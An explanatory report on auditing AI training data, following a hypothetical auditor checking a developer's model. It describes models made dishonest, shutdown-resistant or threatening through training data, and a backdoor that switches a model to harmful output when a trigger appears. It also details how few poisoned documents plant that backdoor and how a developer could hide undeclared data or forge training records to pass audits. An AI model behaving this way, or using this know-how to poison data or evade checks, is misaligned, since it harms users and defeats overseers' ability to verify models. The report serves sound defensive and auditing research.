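Thiel found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In his report, he called this a significant undercount. About 30 per cent of the links he checked were dead, so he could not examine images that developers might have downloaded earlier and used for training. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times as high.

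LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It matched the dataset against 16.2 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations, as well as Thiel's own, and found 2,236 suspect links without opening any of them. If LAION had removed only those links, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of links to abuse images. It therefore removed about 65 million entries, nearly all of them harmless, to make the dangerous links hard to pick out (LAION, 2024), and reissued the dataset in August 2024. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound, which is fair for images on those lists but doesn't account for images that nobody has yet identified.

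LAION-5B was publicly available, and many people had downloaded it before Thiel began. The paper that introduced it had 1,331 citations by the time Knowing Machines published *Models All the Way*. In 2021, a LAION engineer wrote that its filters were not guaranteed to have caught everything. In August 2022, someone reported a suspicious caption on Hugging Face and waited seven months for an answer. Before Thiel's results came out, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist said that others had looked for abuse images and found none. Thiel had access to the fingerprint lists, partners who could legally confirm the matches, and several months for the work.

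He still needed the dataset to be public. He told Hendrix he suspects other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders cannot check those whose makers keep their data secret.

### Inspecting secret data under a court's supervision

A lawsuit can open a secret dataset to the other side's experts. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the company set up two virtual machines (simulated computers) on its own equipment, where the newspaper's experts could search the training data. The Times's lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they and the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers erased their results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original file names and folders, so the recovered results could not show where the company had used the articles. The lawyers said they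 had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI disputed their account.

The newspaper knew what to search for because it had the text of its own articles. Osei would also depend on the developer's equipment, but without that advantage. If she had to work on Tarnbrook's machines, she would want to record her results elsewhere and check the documents she saw against the published hash tree.

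### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

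They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models normally get more data, so they used about 20 training tokens per weight, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. They repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

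Planting 100 poisoned documents in the training data failed to create a backdoor, but 250 worked in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data, which is about 600 times less than the 0.1 per cent previously assumed necessary.

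Souly and colleagues found the same for fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated backdoors, such as Heron's insecure code, need more documents. Their largest model is less than a fifth of Heron's size. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives later fine-tuning for safety. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The main experiment shows that a bigger dataset gives much less protection than people had assumed, but not that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial chatbot.

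### How large a sample would catch them

Suppose a dataset of *N* documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and an auditor reads a random fraction *f* of it. The chance of missing any one poisoned document is 1 − *f*, so the chance of missing all 250 is about (1 − *f*)^250. For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, this must equal 5 per cent, which gives *f* ≈ 1.2 per cent. The fraction is the same for any large dataset, so the number of documents the auditor must read grows in proportion to *N*.

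The largest model in the experiment trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with the training data for OLMo-2-32B, which Liu and colleagues indexed, and for Heron.

| Dataset | Documents | Poisoned documents | Sample for a 95% chance of including one | Reading time for one person, at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
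| Largest model in the experiment | 260 million | 250 | 3.1 million | 26 working years |
| OLMo-2-32B, if someone had poisoned it | 3.2 billion | 250 | 38 million | About 315 working years |
| Heron | 2 billion | 500 | 12 million | About 100 working years |

Osei could share the reading among a hundred people and finish Heron's sample in a year. The sample's 12 million documents would probably include one to five of the poisoned ones, and whoever read one would have to recognise it as poisoned. Even the crude poison in the experiment, ordinary text that turns into nonsense, would not stand out much in data from the web. Elazar and colleagues found ten question marks in a row 9 million times in C4 alone. Heron's poison looks like ordinary careless programming, and some training data can change a model's behaviour even if a reader would find nothing wrong with any document in it.

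## Can a dataset that reads as harmless still change a model in unexpected ways?

Heron's fine-tuning dataset is far smaller than its two billion training documents, and Osei can read all of it. If it holds 10,000 example conversations, reading them at a minute each would take her about four working weeks. She could read every conversation and still not know how training on them changed Heron. Researchers have found several kinds of data that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader would not guess.

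### Number lists that pass on a preference

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Their best-known experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated it in these steps:

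1. They gave the teacher a system prompt such as "You love owls."
2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, for example, an owl-loving teacher continued with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.
3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned the student on the remaining requests and replies, without the system prompt.
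5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal, using 50 different wordings.

When the teacher model favoured cats and the student was trained on 25,800 number lists, the student named cats up to 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for the original model. Students also mentioned the favoured animal in answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a short story.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured how a system prompt about loving an animal changed the teacher's activations, the numbers each layer of a model computes as it processes text. On average, the prompt pushed the activations in one fairly consistent direction. When they cancelled that push while the teacher wrote its number lists, students trained on the lists acquired almost none of the preference. The preference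 passed on again when they removed the system prompt and added the push directly to the teacher's activations. Training on the lists shifted the student's activations in a similar direction.

This would explain why the effect is strong only when teacher and student start from the same model. The push towards cats also slightly changes which digits a model writes, in a way that depends on that model's weights. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those digits by acquiring the push, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a different model, the same digits are not connected with cats in this way. A Qwen model trained on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed, and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different models.

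A reader could find the trigger and gibberish in the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, but a cat-loving teacher model's number lists contain no such signs. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, traces the effect to the 5 to 18 per cent of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen a different token. Osei would need to know what the other teachers would have written to spot these tokens.

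Tarnbrook could recreate this experiment by accident. Developers often train on text that other models wrote, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists such text among the model's training data. If an earlier version of Heron wrote some of the example conversations, the two versions could share a starting model, and the new one could pick up a quirk from the old one. It is less clear how serious such a quirk could be, because most studies have tested simple preferences, such as a favourite animal.

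### Does the effect depend on the fine-tuning method?

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust them. The rank sets how many independent directions the adjustment can take. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained student models on 10,000 number lists at many LoRA ranks. The effect was weak at very low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and faded at high ranks. Full fine-tuning produced no effect, which Blank and colleagues also found. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings. If they were right, Osei could stop worrying about it once Tarnbrook showed that it had used full fine-tuning.

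Feng and colleagues challenged this conclusion. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and low ranks need larger steps, but Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank. When Feng and colleagues did the same, they got the same hump-shaped curve. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the hump disappeared, and the trait transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks.

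A fully fine-tuned student trained on 25,800 number lists named cats only 3 per cent of the time, but one trained on 500,000 showed the trait strongly. Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. Even after 40 passes over 10,000 lists, high-rank students stayed below the level reached after two passes over 25,800 different lists.

Feng and colleagues have the stronger argument. They can reproduce and explain the earlier result, and an artefact of LoRA should not appear without LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also reports that the effect persists at ranks 64 and 256, and that fully fine-tuned students generate cats more often than the original model. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes an independent experiment that produced the hump, but reports that it disappears with tuned learning rates and enough data. However, Feng and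 colleagues reported each rank at the learning rate that passed on the trait most strongly, so their figures show how large the effect can be, and an ordinary training run may produce a much smaller one.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on number lists from a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named wolves 97.9 per cent of the time when tested with the same system prompt, but only 0.9 per cent of the time with Qwen's standard one, below the original model's 8.9 per cent. Feng and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing, so they did not check whether the effect survives a change of prompt. Osei could therefore test Heron under the wrong system prompt and miss a trait that customers would see every day.

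Sampling a model's answers can also miss a trait that is still developing. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, an earlier account of the Feng experiments, tracks one fully fine-tuned student model through training. For the first thousand steps, the student almost never mentioned cats in its answers, although the probability it assigned to the word rose steadily.

Tarnbrook might try to remove the hidden signal by rewording its data. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts, or mixing data from several teachers, mostly suppressed the effect. But *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that students trained on paraphrased data still acquired the trait in many configurations. Filtering has limits too. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned data passed filters that had been given information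 about the attack.

### Insecure code, old bird names and business skills

Data with an obvious meaning can also have side effects. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. In later work on what they call weird generalisation, they fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. An auditor might well notice that either dataset was odd, and could correctly describe it as code with security holes or a list of old bird names, but still not expect its effect on the model.

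An ordinary-looking dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), which cites Anthropic's own account. The problem came to light only after Anthropic had released the model. Anthropic left out this part of the training, which also covered resistance to hostile AI agents, when it made Claude Opus 4.8.

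The system card for Opus 4.8 reports mixed changes from Opus 4.7. Anthropic measured a tenfold improvement in a test of overconfidence. In a simulation where the model runs a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992 at the highest effort setting. Opus 4.8 was also easier to manipulate when operating a computer. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt to slip it malicious instructions succeeded 7.14 per cent of the time, against 0.46 per cent for Opus 4.7. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the loss of resistance probably came from removing that training. The two models differ in other ways, so the figures don't show how much the dataset contributed. They are consistent with a dataset that taught useful skills and dishonesty together, which a developer checking only for the skills would have approved.

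### How well can researchers predict a side effect?

Until recently, there were too few known examples to measure how well an auditor could foresee such effects. Ye and colleagues, from the research group Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, assembled 6,575 datasets with side effects, each with about 150 questions and answers. Each dataset makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if it were the nineteenth century.

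Ye and colleagues wanted each dataset to have three properties, and used language models to measure all of them:

- **Elicitation** means that training on the dataset makes the behaviour more common. They fine-tuned a model on the dataset and asked it 75 to 96 questions, most of which did not mention the behaviour. A second model, acting as judge, scored each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. The average had to exceed the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model before fine-tuning.
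- **Naturalness** means that the dataset reads like ordinary fine-tuning data. A judge saw two datasets at a time and picked the one that looked more like part of a real collection. Ye and colleagues turned many such comparisons into a rating, much as chess federations rate players from the results of their games.
- **Surprise** means that someone reading the data would not expect the behaviour. In one version, a language model read the data and listed four possible side effects. A judge scored how closely each guess matched the true behaviour, and the surprise score was one minus the best match. In the other version, three models each picked from a list of behaviours, and the surprise score was the share that picked wrongly.

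Judges rated many of the datasets as natural as Tulu 3, a real public fine-tuning collection. They rated the insecure code from the Betley experiment far less natural. For 20 per cent of the datasets, all three models picked the wrong behaviour from the list. One of these datasets consists of everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

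Unlike subliminal learning from number lists, most of these effects do not depend on a particular starting model. Ye and colleagues built the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion weights, then fine-tuned five others on them, the largest with 14 billion. About 72 per cent of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. This share was 84 per cent for datasets whose effect the predicting models had predicted correctly, but 53 per cent for those whose effect all three had predicted wrongly.

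Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning researchers to guess which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. The study used 64 datasets, eight for each behaviour, with a range of surprise and naturalness scores. Each researcher read nine datasets, one of which was an attention check that openly contained the behaviour. Ye and colleagues excluded the four researchers who got the check wrong, which left 21 people and 168 predictions.

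Many datasets turned out to produce several behaviours, so Ye and colleagues accepted a guess if it named any behaviour the dataset actually produced. They also scored the guesses against only the behaviour each dataset was built to produce.

| Who guessed | Any behaviour the dataset produces | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
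| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers learned something from the data, since luck alone would rarely produce 63 per cent over 168 guesses, but they didn't learn much. About 67 per cent of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time without reading anything would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited from this, because it usually answered "resisting shutdown" when it missed the intended behaviour, and most of its remaining correct answers came from those cases. The last column is therefore a better measure of how well each of them read the data.

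The study's task was easier than Osei's in some ways. The researchers knew that every dataset had a side effect and had only eight possibilities to choose from, while Osei doesn't know whether the conversations have any side effect and would have to think of the possibilities herself. The test also included no harmless datasets, so it didn't measure how often reviewers would wrongly flag one.

In other ways the researchers had a harder job than Osei. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, while Osei has weeks. The screen showed 10 of the 150 examples unless they asked for more, which they did about a third of the time. Ye and colleagues also built the datasets to be hard to predict, and a company's ordinary data may be easier, so the 63 per cent isn't an estimate of how often reviewers miss side effects in practice.

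The datasets are imperfect test cases because they are small and artificial, the behaviours often remain fairly rare after training, and some side effects don't appear when someone repeats the fine-tuning. Even so, if Osei reads Tarnbrook's conversations and finds nothing alarming, she has learned little about side effects that don't show in the text. The failed attention checks suggest that a quick reading can also miss behaviour that is visible there.

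### Predicting the effect without training

An auditor could instead use the model itself to estimate what a dataset will do. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call this task Data2Behavior and propose a method that changes no weights:

1. Run the original model on each training example and record its activations at the last token.
2. Average these over the whole dataset, which gives one list of numbers for each layer.
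3. Multiply the averages by a chosen strength and add them to the model's activations while it answers test questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?"
4. Count how often the answers show the suspected bias.

The tests used four datasets designed to make a model favour something that the text never mentions. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, when asked to read the data, found anything in any of them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, named the favoured thing.

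| Favoured thing | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the method predicted a rise but greatly underestimated it. For New York City, it predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply. Wang and colleagues tried several strengths in step 3 and reported the best result. An auditor who hasn't yet trained the model would not know which strength that was, so the method would probably do worse in practice. The datasets consisted entirely of biased examples, and Wang and colleagues expect a mixture of biased and normal ones to be harder.

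However, the method took only about 450 seconds of computing for the panda dataset, against 2,519 for fine-tuning. It also correctly predicted that fine-tuning on harmless instructions unrelated to safety would raise the share of unsafe answers, though it overestimated the increase. The share rose from 40.75 to 44.85 per cent, and the method had predicted 52.10 per cent.

Blank and colleagues tested a related idea on 16 animals. They added the push for each animal to the original model's activations and measured how often the model then named that animal. In Qwen2.5-7B, this rate predicted fairly well which preferences would pass to a student through number lists, with a correlation of 0.75. Preferences for the four animals whose push had no effect did not transfer at all. But they needed the teacher's system prompt to compute the push, and Osei would not have that prompt for number lists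 of unknown origin.

Both methods also require the auditor to name the suspected behaviour first. Wang and colleagues were able to predict a liking for pandas because they asked about animals. Osei might ask about thousands of animals, politicians and cities and still miss the one thing that Heron's data has changed.

She could also fine-tune a copy of the model on the dataset and see how it changes, which gives direct evidence but takes more resources. She would need Heron's weights from before fine-tuning, along with the learning rate, method and system prompt Tarnbrook used, because the experiments on number lists show that changing any of these can turn a strong effect into none. If Tarnbrook has already trained Heron, she can test the finished model or examine its weights, but customers may already have encountered any side effect she finds.

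## Can a developer prove which data produced a model?

Osei has read Tarnbrook's example conversations and searched its two billion documents, but she has only the company's word that it trained Heron on them. To check this, she needs evidence about the training run itself.

### Repeating the training run

The most direct check would be for Osei to repeat Heron's whole training run on her own computers, using the declared data, code and settings, and compare the resulting weights with Tarnbrook's.

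Checking a developer's claim by repeating the training run would take as much computing power as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government auditing every developer this way would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

The comparison would not settle the matter either, because a mismatch would not show that Tarnbrook had lied. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives 1. GPUs, the chips that do most of the work in training, add many numbers in parallel, and *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that different chips can combine them in different orders. Each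 training step builds on the slightly different weights from the step before, so two honest runs end with different weights and different hashes.

### Proof-of-Learning

An auditor can reduce both problems by checking short stretches of the run. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced this method, partly to settle disputes over who owns a model. The owner can produce a log of the training, which someone who stole only the finished model would lack. The log contains checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, along with the data and settings used between them. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the steps to the next, and measures how far her result is from the logged one. Because she starts each stretch from a logged checkpoint, rounding differences have little time to build up.

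The verifier must decide how large a difference to tolerate. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that she sets the threshold above the differences between honest repeats of the same training steps, and far below the distance between two complete training runs with different random choices.

Forgers can exploit this tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance measure reduces all the weights to one number, so many different checkpoints can fall within the threshold. A match shows only that the logged data could plausibly have led to the next checkpoint. According to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a forger can sometimes replace training examples with others that change the weights in almost the same way, so a log that names the wrong data can still pass. Reuel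 and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 showing that forgers could produce false proofs with few resources.

Proof-of-Learning was also meant to stop only forgers who use less computing power than the original training run. That is a reasonable assumption about a thief, but a developer hiding part of its data has already done the run and might use more computing power to keep the data secret.

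### The training transcript

Choi and colleagues therefore define a harder problem, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. Suppose Tarnbrook wants to convince Osei that a certain dataset produced Heron's weights. With high probability, Osei must accept Tarnbrook's evidence if the claim is true and reject it if Tarnbrook names a different dataset, even if Tarnbrook put more resources into the deception than into the training. Choi and colleagues offer tests that catch many kinds of lie but have no mathematical guarantee, and they do not claim to have solved the problem.

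The tests require a training transcript, which contains the dataset, its order in training, the code and settings, and the checkpoints *W*₀, *W*₁, *W*₂, up to the finished weights. The data used between one checkpoint and the next is called a segment.

Tarnbrook could cheat by inventing checkpoints that no training produced. It could also rig a real run so that the wrong data leads to the right weights. In the crudest version, it would claim that Heron's starting weights, which should be random, happened to be the finished ones. Osei would then find nothing wrong, because there would be no training to check.

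### Re-running a segment

To check segment *i*, Osei loads the checkpoint before it, *W*ᵢ₋₁, and trains on the declared data. This gives her own version of the next checkpoint, *Ŵ*ᵢ, which she compares with Tarnbrook's version, *W*ᵢ:

error = distance(*Ŵ*ᵢ, *W*ᵢ) ÷ average of distance(*Ŵ*ᵢ, *W*ᵢ₋₁) and distance(*W*ᵢ, *W*ᵢ₋₁)

The distance is the straight-line distance, calculated over all the weights instead of three dimensions. The error is this distance as a proportion of the average distance the two versions moved during the segment. If both versions moved 50 units from the starting checkpoint and ended 1 unit apart, the error is 0.02.

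Osei accepts the segment if the error is below a threshold that honest repeats would almost always stay under. Choi and colleagues consider this their most reliable test, but repeating a segment takes as much compute as training on it did. Osei has enough compute to repeat only a few segments, so she needs less compute-intensive tests for the rest.

### What a model remembers from its latest data

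A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues use this difference to check whether a checkpoint was really trained on the data listed before it in the transcript.

They start from the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a document *d* and a set of weights *W*, the memorisation score is:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on *d*

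Held-out texts are documents kept out of training for comparison. The score for *d* is the model's average loss on these texts minus its loss on *d*, so losses of 3.2 and 3.0 give a score of 0.2. The jump in memorisation over a training segment is the score at the checkpoint after the segment minus the score at the checkpoint before it. If *d* scored 0.01 before the segment and 0.2 after it, the jump is 0.19, which suggests that the model trained on *d* during that segment.

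One document proves little, because some texts are easy to predict anyway. Averaged over many documents, the score clearly peaks at the checkpoint right after the training segment containing the document, then fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues found this in GPT-2 and in the Pythia models, whose developer has published the exact order of their training data. The effect was clearer in larger models. Near the end of training, it was faint in the Pythia model with 70 million weights but still clear in the one with a billion.

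The jumps also let Osei estimate how much of a segment Tarnbrook skipped:

1. She measures the jump for a sample of held-out texts and finds the value that 10 per cent of them fall below.
2. She measures the jump for a sample of the documents declared for the segment and counts how many fall below the same value.
3. She divides the second percentage by the first.

Documents that Heron never trained on should behave like the held-out ones, a tenth of which fall below the value. If 2 per cent of the declared documents fall below it, the result is 0.2, so Tarnbrook skipped at most about 20 per cent of the segment. If Tarnbrook had skipped 30 per cent, the skipped documents alone would have put 3 per cent of the total below the value. The result is only an upper limit, because some documents that Heron did train on also fall below the value. A high result gives Osei a reason to re-run the segment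 but does not prove that anything is missing.

### A seed computed from the dataset

Memorisation tests can expose invented checkpoints, but they can't rule out a rigged training run. To prevent one, Choi and colleagues don't let the developer choose the starting weights or the order of the data, both of which a cheat would want to control.

Computers make "random" choices by running a formula on a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same choices. Tarnbrook would have to compute its seed, *s*, from the dataset:

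*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*)

Here *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the documents, ∘ means joining strings end to end, and *r* is a random number that lets Tarnbrook try several runs on the same data. The seed determines Heron's starting weights, the order of the documents and which documents Tarnbrook holds out. Osei can recompute the seed from the documents' hashes and check that it matches the transcript.

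If Tarnbrook changes one comma in the declared dataset, the seed changes, and with it the starting weights and the whole order of the documents. Tarnbrook also can't write a document designed to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it would need to know the weights when training reaches that document. Those weights depend on the order, which depends on the finished text of every document.

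Osei still has to check that the training followed the declared order. She samples documents that the seed assigns to a segment and counts how many have a larger jump than the typical training document. If the declared order were false, each document would have an even chance of a larger jump. If 70 out of 100 have one, luck is a very unlikely explanation, since 100 coin tosses give 70 or more heads only about once in 25,000 attempts.

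This defence works only if Tarnbrook can't keep trying values of *r* until an honest run on the wrong data ends near Heron's weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an impossible number of attempts, because training a large network can end at any of a vast number of widely separated sets of weights. They acknowledge that the argument fails for some simple models, which reach nearly the same weights from any starting point.

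### Which false transcripts the tests caught

Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They then built four kinds of false transcript.

| False transcript | How they built it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | They switched from one training run to another after the ninth checkpoint | The weights jumped abruptly, and the model showed no memory of the segments before the join |
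| Invented checkpoints | They trained up to the fifth checkpoint, then filled the gap to a final model with blends of the two | The blends showed no sign of having just trained on the declared segments |
| Omitted data | They skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the declared data | The estimate of omitted data rose, even for small omissions |
| Undeclared extra data | In one segment, they added 50 per cent more web text, or 5 per cent of computer code | Re-running the segment gave noticeably different weights |

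Checking only the model's average loss on held-out text would have missed the blended checkpoints, because the researchers could choose blends that kept this loss looking normal throughout. A memorisation test on 1 per cent of the data still exposed them.

The memorisation and ordering tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training. For each segment, the auditor measures the loss on four samples, each as large as 1 per cent of the segment. Measuring loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓. This excludes re-running segments, which the auditor would need to do for any that look suspicious and for a few chosen at random.

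The estimate of omitted data worked for the Pythia models with 410 million and a billion weights, but was of little use for the 70-million-weight model.

### Undeclared extra data

Undeclared training data is hard to detect because the auditor does not have it. Osei can calculate a memorisation score for any document on Tarnbrook's list, but not for one that Tarnbrook left off. In the GPT-2 experiment, the memorisation test found no difference between the honest transcript and those with undeclared web text or code.

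The seed doesn't solve this problem either, because Tarnbrook could train on the declared documents in the right order and slip batches of other documents in between.

Osei can look for indirect signs of extra data, which usually moves the weights further, so an altered segment may stand out from its neighbours. Tarnbrook could disguise the extra data by skipping an equal amount of declared data, although Osei might then detect the gap using the omission estimate. Choi and colleagues also suggest that a dishonest developer might temporarily train with a lower learning rate than it declared, so that the weights move less.

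If the altered segment does not stand out, Osei has to choose segments to re-run at random. Suppose Tarnbrook altered one of 18 segments and she re-runs two. She has an 11 per cent chance of picking the altered one, and the check takes 11 per cent as much computation as the original training. To be 95 per cent sure of finding it, she would have to re-run all 18. If Tarnbrook had altered nine segments, she would have a 76 per cent chance of picking at least one of them by re-running two.

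These odds assume that re-running an altered segment always exposes it. Choi and colleagues say their method does not detect small additions of data, so it cannot yet find copyright violations or backdoors. A pirated novel is a tiny part of a segment, and the difference it makes to the weights could be too small to distinguish from the differences that hardware produces. The method can also miss small direct edits to the weights.

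The method does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks. The model produces this data during training, so the developer cannot hash it in advance to obtain a seed.

Even a perfect test would not reveal Heron's backdoor, because the five hundred poisoned documents are in the dataset Tarnbrook declared. If an employee had instead added the documents during training without recording them, the transcript would be false, but the addition would probably be too small for these tests to catch.

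Osei also needs the entire dataset, the code and every checkpoint, which are most of what Tarnbrook would want to keep from competitors. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Osei would also need hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

### Later tests and attacks

To catch smaller deviations, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) have since proposed Proof-of-Training-Steps, in *Pots*, in which the auditor checks a training step as soon as it finishes. The auditor starts from the same weights as the trainer and repeats the step on the declared batch, but updates only the model's last layer, which produces the prediction, or its last few layers. She then compares the updated layers with the trainer's.

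The tests used four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights and batches that secretly contained poisoned examples. When a quarter of a batch was poisoned, a trigger that made the model refuse harmless requests worked 69 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. For most models, checking the last layer revealed a difference once 10 per cent of the batch was poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, the difference appeared only at 50 per cent, but checking a few more layers improved detection. The check ran up to three times as fast as the training step.

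At that speed, checking every step would still take at least a third as long as the original training. Seddik and colleagues suggest checking random steps instead, but they tested only fine-tuning, and the auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer. Poisoning a tenth of a batch is also a very crude attack. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to backdoor a model, and nobody has shown that this check would detect a batch containing just one of them.

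In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report that forgers have defeated schemes that re-run training. They also defeated a scheme that checks only statistical patterns in the checkpoints. They argue that such schemes keep failing because their designers relied on intuition and experiments to decide what distinguishes an honest record from a forged one.

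Their alternative starts from the checkpoints and constructs artificial training data that would have produced them. If new models trained on that data perform well on real examples, the record is probably genuine, and if they perform badly, it is probably forged. This could help a court choose between two companies that claim the same model. It does not help Osei, because it assumes that a forger wants to avoid the cost of training, whereas Tarnbrook would have done the training and hidden some of the data.

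OVIG compares gradients, the numbers that determine how each training step changes the weights. Su and colleagues first measured how much gradients differ between honest runs on different GPUs, then treated larger differences as evidence of cheating. They tested OVIG against an attacker who knew the rules and tried to change selected answers while leaving benchmark scores nearly the same. The attacker beat Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data in at least one setting each, but never beat OVIG. OVIG increased the amount of computation by 14.3 per cent.

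OVIG is designed for a customer who writes the training instructions and pays another company to carry them out. The committee that checks the work sees the data. Su and colleagues do not claim that OVIG catches changes too small to show up in the gradients.

*Training Witnesses*, tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, comes closest to solving the problem of extra data. At each step, software on the trainer's machine records a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update and a hash of the batch. It then uses a hash of that record to decide whether to repeat the step and check the result, so the trainer cannot tell which steps will be checked until it has committed to what it did. Repeating about 1 per cent of steps added at most 19 per cent to training time for the largest model.

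In those tests, the method almost always detected added, removed or swapped data in the amounts that earlier research had found were enough to poison a model. The tests spread the altered data evenly through the run, which makes it easier to detect. If a trainer hides data in 300 separate steps and each step has a 1 per cent chance of being checked, the auditor will catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time, but if the trainer fits all the data into one step, the chance is 1 per cent.

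The record can also help a novelist check that her book was not in the training data, which an ordinary hash tree cannot show. The record stores a hash of every short sequence of tokens, so she can hash passages from her book and look for matches. Reworded passages would not match.

The weak point is the program that signs the record, because it runs on the trainer's own computer. Its designers disguised the code and assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory entering a public ranking, but a company with a lot to hide could put much more effort into breaking the program.

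### Training on attested hardware

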